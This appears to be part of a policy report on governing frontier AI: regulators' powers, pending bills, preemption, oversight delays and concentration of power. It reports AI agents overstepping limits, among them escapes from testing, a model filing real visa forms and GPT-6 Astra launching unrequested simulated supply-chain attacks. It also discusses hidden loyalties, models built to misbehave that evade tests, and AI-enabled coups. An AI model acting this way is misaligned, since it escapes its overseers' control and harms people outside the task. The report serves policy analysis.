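| CAISSI (US) | No | Only if the company agrees | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | No | No | No | No | No |
| FTC (US) | Yes, by subpoena | No, but it can demand a company's own results | Yes, if it proves unfair or deceptive conduct | Only through a court or a settlement | Usually only for breaking an earlier order or rule |
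| AI Security Institute (UK) | No | Only if the company agrees | No | No | No |

### The European AI Office

The AI Office starts by asking a company for documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must name its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

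The maximum EU fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, whereas the maximum penalty in Illinois for a first skipped audit is $1 million.

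The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. They went out on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing.

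In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests from the EU AI Office. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the summer's break-ins and that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Requests come before any formal proceedings, so a fine or an order could still take a long time.

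Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The Act regulates models on the market, and these agents were still being tested. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

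Under that reading, the office could act after an escape but could not require the containment that might prevent one. It would also be odd to punish a company for lacking safeguards that the law did not require until the model escaped. A court may have to settle the question.

Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves the judgement to the company. The Commission now has the power to make that judgement itself, though this power won't be seriously tested until the Commission disagrees with a developer that wants to sell.

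### Testers who need permission

CAISSI and the British institute can examine a model only if its developer lets them. The terms of CAISSI's testing are also secret. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished its testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether any model has failed.

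In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A longer copy of the story, HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, adds that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Some people expect closer ties with the White House to bring the centre influence and money, but critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes.

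CAISSI still contributes to some public work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test that the centre developed with the company Scale AI. It has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or bad purposes. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

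The British institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget and publishes more. On 28 September it reported its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that others rely on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the task. Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

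The public learned of this result 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The released version refuses advanced hacking requests, which may well have been an adequate response. But the institute had no power to delay the release if it thought otherwise, and the British government's September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill that might give it that power.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

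President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and keep the US ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its first formal meeting, on 15 October, started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules.

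The task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was filling in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic disclosed the episode in October, prompting the task force to warn developers to report incidents immediately.

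MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has since put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting system, and that Clayton said mandatory reporting is under consideration. For now, developers have only voluntary practices for handling incidents, which three federal agencies published the day after the first meeting. Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would come through the FTC or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

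The FTC has gone further than any other American body. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for information, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make executives testify under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

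The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer claimed that its agents stay within the limits customers set, while its own tests showed otherwise, the agency could call the claim deceptive. It has also acted against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data, and it could extend that reasoning to careless testing. Because consumer law is not a licensing system, the FTC can more easily punish a company for making false claims about a dangerous model than for building one and describing it honestly. A typical case ends in an order that binds the company for years, and serious fines follow only if the company breaks it.

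The Justice Department announced its Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The task force coordinates the department's cases involving AI and recommends which to prioritise, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Besides helping with enforcement, it advises on legislation that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

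OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The AI Office sent its first requests about five weeks later, and the FTC sent its subpoenas after about twelve weeks. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days will end nearly seven months after the disclosure.

### The FRONTIER Act and a new department

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the Commerce Department many of the powers that CAISSI lacks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations.

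A new under secretary for AI security would license those organisations. If a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict its AI development, and a company that refused could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports.

Because the power covers development, it could apply to a research model that nobody plans to release. Licensing would also help with the shortage of trustworthy auditors. The word "imminent" is as much a weakness here as in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft requires a federal judge's approval, whereas this proposal leaves the decision to a cabinet member. A judge would take longer but would be harder for a president to influence.

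Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package combining this bill with others. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Sanders-Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and developers of advanced systems would need its approval before deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could go ahead unless the commerce secretary stopped them. The difference would matter most when officials are overworked, because a staff shortage would delay deployment under the Sanders-Casar bill, but under the FRONTIER Act it could let a company proceed with a dangerous model because officials hadn't noticed the danger.

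A new department would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much simpler agency to staff, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Senator-elect Adam Hamilton of Kansas prefers an expert agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kornbluh, who campaigns for stronger AI rules, points out that such a commission would be less independent of the White House than commissions used to be, because the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

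She also describes a bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. This would address two gaps in the American system, where companies now choose their own evaluators and release rules don't cover models that companies use only internally.

### Who decides, Washington or the states

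The hardest question in these negotiations is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would stop states from regulating how developers build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on how people use AI would remain in force, as would general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

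Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case. A model is the same in every state, and working out three reporting deadlines with three different starting points doesn't make it safer. A federal agency can also see classified intelligence about foreign attacks, which state officials usually can't.

Opponents of a federal ban on state rules about AI development worry about what would replace the state laws. Those laws are the main binding safety rules that American frontier developers face, and states have moved faster than Congress. California may go further with proposals that Kornbluh describes from an expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom. They would require companies to prove their shutdown systems work, have state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest developers, and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The federal ban could prevent these proposals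 from taking effect.

One compromise is a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states require more. The Beyer-Jacobs bill takes this approach. A floor protects residents of stricter states but doesn't address the industry's complaint about having to follow several sets of rules.

The timing of a federal law could matter as much as its content. If state laws lapsed on the day the president signed the federal one, but the new under secretary needed 18 months to license the first assessors, Illinois would lose its audits with no federal replacement in the meantime. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

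The administration can also challenge state laws without Congress. Bracewell reports that the Justice Department's task force will absorb the work of an earlier one, which the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. These lawsuits are slow and their outcomes uncertain, but the threat of one could make a state hesitate.

### What the next Congress could do

From January, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 House Democrats, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

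Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules, thinks a bill could get 60 votes but doubts that strong rules could survive a veto. He expects more success with measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft and tightening export controls. He thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might also attract large majorities, but he is less sure of these.

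Congress could add money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to a spending bill, which the president can veto only by risking a government shutdown. Senators can also delay or reject the president's nominees. The fastest route is probably a committee hearing, because it doesn't need the president's signature. A committee could ask executives under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have withheld embarrassing test results. Their answers would give legislators facts that now come mostly from the companies' own reports, but would not bind the companies to do anything.

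The change of majority could also alter the bargain over preemption. Trump wants few binding rules, and Democrats have less reason to trade state laws for a weak federal one. He could still refuse to sign any bill that leaves the states free to act. State laws would then stay in force, so a stalemate in Washington would suit supporters of stricter rules better than it would suit the companies.

### An international agency

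National bodies can't inspect a data centre in another country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI agency on the same model.

National regulators would come first, requiring notice of large training runs, then risk assessments, data-centre inspections and eventually approval of releases. The international agency would set common standards and check that each country enforced them. Countries that did not take part would lose access to the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join.

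Chips make inspection more practical than it sounds. Many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies worldwide, while each kind of equipment on the nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors might also be able to detect hidden training without reading anyone's data or seeing what a chip is computing. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

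The comparison with nuclear power is limited because anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them indefinitely, which nobody can do with uranium. Belfield also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken his case. Algorithms have been improving quickly, as the trends behind compute thresholds show. He expects the institutions to grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes over years or decades, and the American institute is in poor shape to lead that cooperation.

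The US and China have taken a much smaller step. In September, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it gives neither side the right to inspect anything. In China, Trump said the US opposes "anything to control" the technology, Kornbluh reports. Saxena writes that Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill that would let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on safety tests and verification methods. That work could be useful if the two governments ever want a treaty.

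### How far AI moves while a law takes effect

Illinois signed its audit law in July 2026, and audits begin in 2028, about 18 months later. One way to judge that delay is by the growth in METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold (4.5 doublings) in those 18 months.

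If the best models could manage 16-hour tasks when Illinois signed the law, models at the start of 2028 would manage tasks of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 6.2 | About 71-fold |
| 4 months | Rounded from later estimates | 4.5 | About 23-fold |
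| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | 2.8 | About 7-fold |

METR published the 89-day and 196-day figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires a model to succeed 80 percent of the time.

None of these is a safe forecast. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and the example starts at that length. Progress could also slow down or speed up. Kornbluh writes that METR recently found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. And being able to do tasks 23 times as long wouldn't necessarily make a model 23 times as dangerous.

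Even sevenfold growth is large, but how much harm the delay does depends on what the law says. A duty to keep tamper-proof logs makes sense whatever the agents can do, while a fixed list of dangerous abilities written in 2026 may omit the one that matters in 2028. The Illinois audit should hold up fairly well, because auditors will compare each company's conduct with a plan that the company reviews every year. The delay also gives companies and auditors time to prepare for audits that still have no agreed standards. But once the audits begin, they will be a year apart, which means an eightfold change between them at four months per doubling.

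### Rules that can change without a new law

Legislators can avoid some of this delay by setting an aim and letting an agency set the numbers, as the EU does with its compute threshold. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much like the biosafety levels for laboratories. Six months is 1.5 doublings in the example, or almost a threefold increase.

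Delegating thresholds to an agency makes planning harder for developers, who could begin a long training run under one threshold and finish it under another. It also gives important decisions to officials voters can't remove. American courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of vague laws, so a company could challenge a new threshold in court and delay it. A precise mandate from Congress would be easier to defend but would leave the agency less room to adapt.

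A law can also tie its duties to measured capability, so that a model gets stricter treatment when it passes a test, without officials having to change anything. Choosing the test and the pass mark is difficult. Suppose Congress wanted tighter security for models with too much knowledge of chemistry. DualChem could rank them, but a score of 67 percent wouldn't show whether a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. Because the questions would have to stay secret, companies couldn't check the rule for themselves, and whoever wrote the test would have great influence over whom the law covered.

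Emergency powers work fastest. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could take effect within hours, and the company would have to obey it while appealing. But a company could lose its main product overnight because of evidence that officials had barely had time to examine. Short time limits, published reasons and quick court review would reduce the risk of a mistake and make it harder for a government to use the power against a company it disliked.

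Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule. They suit preemption better than safety duties. A bad three-year ban on state laws would at least end, but if Illinois's July 2026 law were set to expire after two years, it would end a few months after the audits started, and companies would have good reason to delay complying until then. In a divided Congress, a good rule could also lapse because members could not agree on a replacement.

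Kornbluh suggests that the law set a deadline for an agency's rules and a strict default that applies automatically if the agency misses it. Congress has used this approach for hazardous waste. Companies normally gain from delay, but a harsh default would make them want the agency to finish on time. The default would be crude, because legislators would have to write it years in advance. They could limit the damage by making it simple, such as a ban on deploying any model that no outsider has tested.

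A sensible statute would probably spell out the lasting duties, such as keeping logs, reporting incidents and admitting inspectors, and delegate only the numbers and tests that are certain to go out of date.

### Money, staff and capture

These powers have little effect without people to use them. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs, according to Kornbluh. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the cost of a high-assurance audit at several million dollars a year for one company. If each audit cost $3 million, covering the six signatories of the White House Accord would cost $18 million a year, nearly twice CAISSI's budget.

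Oversight bodies have more trouble finding qualified staff than finding money. The people best able to judge frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's stock market listing gave hundreds of its employees more than $100 million each. Government salaries can't compete with that. An agency can borrow specialists from industry or hire them for short periods, but someone who expects to return to a developer may be reluctant to anger it.

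This is one route to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Officials can be captured without being corrupt if they get all their information from the companies and begin to see problems as the companies do. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to HeadTopics. The request is sensible, and CAISSI needs the money, but a centre that owed its growth to OpenAI's lobbying might find it harder to criticise OpenAI.

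The Super Intelligence Force may go further and let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers already have a self-regulatory organisation, which Clayton knows well because he used to chair its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An equivalent for frontier AI would bring in expertise quickly and cost taxpayers little. But it would have only a handful of members, compared with the thousands of firms in the brokers' organisation, and there is currently no agency comparable to the SEC to overrule it.

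Companies can also capture regulation by lobbying for more of it. According to Baker Botts, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that developers may use safety concerns to seek rules that create a "moat" against competitors. Duties that apply only above a high threshold reduce this risk because they spare small companies the cost of complying.

An agency that depends on Congress for its yearly budget can also lose funding after offending a powerful company. Senator Elizabeth Warren insisted on a separate source of money for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and Kornbluh wants the same for an AI agency. Developer fees would provide that money, as they will in New York and Illinois, but there are so few developers that the agency's income would drop noticeably if one left or shrank. Guaranteed funding also makes it harder for elected representatives to discipline an agency that performs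 badly.

Kornbluh would also let state attorneys general and ordinary citizens enforce the federal rules, as some environmental and privacy laws do. A company would gain much less from winning over a single agency. But it might face conflicting demands from dozens of enforcers, which would bring back the industry's main argument for preemption.

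## Power in the hands of companies and governments

Keeping every AI agent within its permissions would not address the fear that AI will give some people too much power, because an obedient agent would also obey a monopolist or a dictator. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants is unlikely to reassure them.

Power could concentrate in at least three ways. A company could gain a permanent lead in AI and in the markets that depend on it. A small group could use AI to seize or keep political power. Or most people could slowly lose influence, without anyone planning it, as companies and governments stop needing their work and cooperation.

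### A company that stays ahead

Leads in technology usually fade because competitors copy the product and hire away the people who made it. A lead in AI might last longer, since frontier developers already delegate part of their research to their own models. A better model speeds up research and brings in revenue to buy more chips, which helps the company build the next model sooner.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two groups on the same growth curve, one further along than the other. If both grow at the same steady rate, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion, but if growth speeds up along the curve, its proportional lead widens. In an invented example, an economy takes eight years to double from 1 to 2, then four years for the next doubling, then two, then one. If group A starts at 2 and group B at 1, after seven years A has reached 16 and B is still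 below 2.

A leader could also use a temporary advantage to make itself hard to displace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape national and international rules while it still has the influence. American law requires a human inventor for a patent, which might slow the filings, but a company could name the employees who directed the AI's work as inventors.

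The example assumes that B learns nothing from A, but B could hire A's staff, buy its products or train a model on their output. In the model by Gundlach and colleagues, the performance gap eventually shrinks while the spending gap grows.

Competition between models also looks healthy now. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called it "pretty ferocious" in August. He pointed to almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. In an earlier speech published by the FTC (2025), he said that AI could be the first real challenge to the big technology companies in decades. Two of those four developers are big technology companies, so the challenge comes only partly from outside. Frequent releases show that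 nobody has won yet, but not whether a lead would last once AI does most of the research.

Ferguson worries more about the supplies developers have to buy. A company with a monopoly in chips, energy or construction could put pressure on the developers that depend on it, or a company could buy control of a bottleneck. The worry is reasonable because so few companies can make advanced chips.

Competition law already covers some of this. American authorities can challenge mergers that would reduce competition, and can sue a company that gains or protects a monopoly by shutting out competitors. But having a monopoly is not itself illegal. A developer that automated its research and far surpassed its competitors, without unfair contracts or acquisitions, might not have broken any competition law.

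Competition cases are also slow. In October 2020, the Justice Department sued Google over its dominance in search, and the judge ruled against the company 46 months later, in August 2024. If the length of the tasks that AI can do doubled every four months, it would double more than eleven times in that period. Blocking a merger before it happens is much faster than undoing a monopoly, so merger control is probably the most useful part of competition law for governing AI.

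### A small group that seizes power

Someone who wants to overthrow a government normally needs many helpers, and helpers can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament building. A dictator has a similar problem, because he depends on soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out his orders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace people who might refuse with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system, so that it tends to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve its users. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

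*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model before anyone outside knows what it can do. Without oversight, they start using it to consolidate power and pursue their own aims. Outsiders who stole the model could do the same.

Armed forces that rely on AI create another opportunity to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to take over the systems that control these forces, including political subversion, cyberattacks and instructions that insiders plant in advance. Taking over one control system could be enough, whereas a general without AI would have to win over thousands of soldiers.

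Nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind, so the evidence concerns only whether the conditions for one exist. Some do already, as developers use models internally before the public sees them, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group. Standard tests also failed to identify models that researchers had trained to misbehave, which suggests that inspections could miss a hidden loyalty too. But human soldiers and officials still do most of the work that a plotter would need to automate, and current models are not reliable enough to trust with a coup. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its authorised limits in tests.

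That unreliability is not very reassuring. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would also make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the systems with the takeover and could not easily use people to supervise them at the same time. If that is right, rules against human plotters also reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems.

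### Rules that could stop a plot

Some limits on government power would apply whether soldiers or machines carried out the orders. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the US Army to enforce domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security. These laws depend on people to enforce them. If an official illegally ordered an AI-controlled force into a city, there might be no officer who could refuse.

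One proposal is therefore to give military AI soldiers' duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a system that refused too readily could fail in a real emergency, and one that judged for itself whether an order was lawful would be harder for legitimate leaders to control. A safer rule might allow refusal only in extreme cases, such as an order to arrest legislators, and send all other cases to a human lawyer. Congress could also require officials from more than one branch of government to approve any change to the system's basic instructions.

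The question of whom a model should obey also arises inside a company. Developers largely decide how a model should rank instructions from the company, its customers and the public. A law could require them to publish that ranking and could forbid exceptions for individual executives. But publication wouldn't reveal a model's hidden loyalty, since the company would leave it out or might not know about it.

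The closest thing to a ban on hidden loyalties is a policy the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026. Under it, a company could face action for secretly shaping a chatbot's answers around ideological goals. The FTC explains that this may contradict what the company tells or implies to consumers about the product. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* gives the example of a company that promises neutrality while deliberately steering its chatbot towards liberal views.

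The policy is still a proposal, and the article reports an argument that the agency may have less legal authority than its political language suggests. The policy is about consumers, so it would do little about a model that secretly favoured its maker while working for an army, or about one that the company used only internally. An agency that decides which answers are ideological could also pressure companies to make their chatbots agree with the government, which would concentrate power instead of limiting it.

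Records of internal use would be more helpful against the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The confidential summaries that California requires, and that Illinois will require from 2027, cover only catastrophic risks from internal use. An executive who used a model to gather compromising information about legislators might cause no deaths or property damage, so the summaries might not cover it. A better record would show who used the most capable systems, for what kind of work and with which safeguards switched off, and an outside auditor could inspect it. Whistleblower protection would also help, because a colleague may notice the plot before an auditor does.

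### People whom institutions no longer need

Power could also shift without anyone seizing it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. Because ordinary people can refuse, these institutions have a reason to take their interests into account. That reason would weaken if AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

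Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that changes in the economy, culture and politics could reinforce one another. For example, if most of a country's income came from automated companies, those companies could pay for lobbying and media that favour further automation, and the resulting policies would increase their income again. They think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, even if each AI system were aligned with its designer's intentions.

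There is little direct evidence of the process that Kulveit et al. describe, in which institutions stop needing people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with AI systems for a more personal kind of disempowerment, such as when a chatbot leaves someone with a distorted view of reality. It treats the process in Kulveit et al. as more permanent and structural, so a person's heavy reliance on a chatbot is not evidence of it. *Who's in Charge?* also expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI agents working alone. In the early stages, some workers would gain influence while others lost it, which could make the overall trend hard to see.

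Whether people would have time to react is uncertain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models companies that choose how many people and AI systems to employ. In one example, companies gradually reduce the human share of their workforce. In another, an industry keeps its human companies until AI production becomes cheaper and then replaces them all. The model also allows a mixture, in which unemployment rises slowly at first and then jumps as AI systems get better at coordinating. The examples use chosen values, not measurements, so they don't predict when any of this would happen, but they suggest that slow change early on is poor evidence that later change will be slow.

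Critics doubt several steps in the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses, without data, that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. This is a strong question, because citizens who lost their jobs could still vote for years afterwards. The paper also argues that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because well-aligned systems could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent people.

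*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit et al., for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption looks doubtful, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new taxes or a ban on new data centres, any of which might slow progress.

People often delegate decisions without losing power, as shareholders do with managers and patients do with surgeons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people who delegate usually keep ways to change the objectives and the rules. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. That definition is demanding, but formal rights alone would not prevent disempowerment. A parliament could still vote on every law when its members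 no longer understood the drafts that AI systems wrote for them.

Some critics expect trustworthy AI advisers to solve the problem, because each person could ask how a policy would affect their influence and vote accordingly. In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a defender of the theory replied that good advisers may not solve collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each has a reason not to. The defender imagined neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might also race to make binding threats, and weaker communities might reject any deal for fear of losing out later. The defender was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent, and nobody has evidence that settles the question.

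No existing law targets gradual disempowerment, and regulators could not yet measure it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military systems, researchers still need a formal framework that defines it. People might not notice small losses of control until they had given up authority. The paper suggests tracking human influence over time once the concept is clear enough. Until then, governments could keep people in charge of decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as the use of force, and record how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations. They could also tax automated companies or give citizens shares in them. This would keep people's incomes up, but payments that the government can cancel would not by themselves give people influence over it.

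### What exists and what is only proposed

| Instrument | What it could help prevent | Already in law | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | A lasting lead for one company | Merger control; bans on illegal monopolies | Rules written specifically for AI |
| Limits on government and military use | Seizure of power; gradual loss of influence | US limits on using the army as police; EU bans on some civilian uses | A duty for military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders |
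| Rules on whom a model obeys | Seizure of power | Little; companies mostly decide | A published ranking with no exceptions for executives |
| Bar on hidden loyalties | Seizure of power | General rules against deceiving consumers | The FTC's policy on ideological steering; compulsory audits |
| Wider access to capable models | All three, in part | Companies may share models but rarely have to | Guaranteed access for courts, legislators and outside researchers |
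| Records of internal use | Seizure of power; a hidden lead | Confidential risk summaries in California, and in Illinois from 2027 | Logs of who used the most capable systems and for what |

### Safety rules as a moat

Some rules that make AI safer also make the industry smaller. Licensing keeps out developers who can't afford to apply as well as reckless ones. Keeping model weights secret protects them from theft, but it also leaves a few insiders in control of the model.

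Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government to let competitors coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson, the FTC chair, later said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. He has also warned that safety rules could become a "moat" protecting developers from competition. His opinion matters because he enforces competition law and is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Baker Botts.

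Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing law already allows companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risk, and that the authorities have said competitors may share information about cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. However, agreeing with a competitor to release fewer models looks like a cartel, unlike telling it about a dangerous flaw. If Congress wants a slower pace, it could order one or let officials attend the talks and publish what the companies agree.

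Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to commercially aligned companies writing the rules for such an important technology under a waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, and all of them have an interest in the outcome.

The argument that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors is much weaker against audits that apply only to the largest companies. The Illinois audit requirement begins at $500 million in annual revenue. A moderately deep audit costs about $1 million, or 0.2 percent of that revenue. The same audit would take 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but the start-up is exempt, so the rule raises costs only for its larger competitors.

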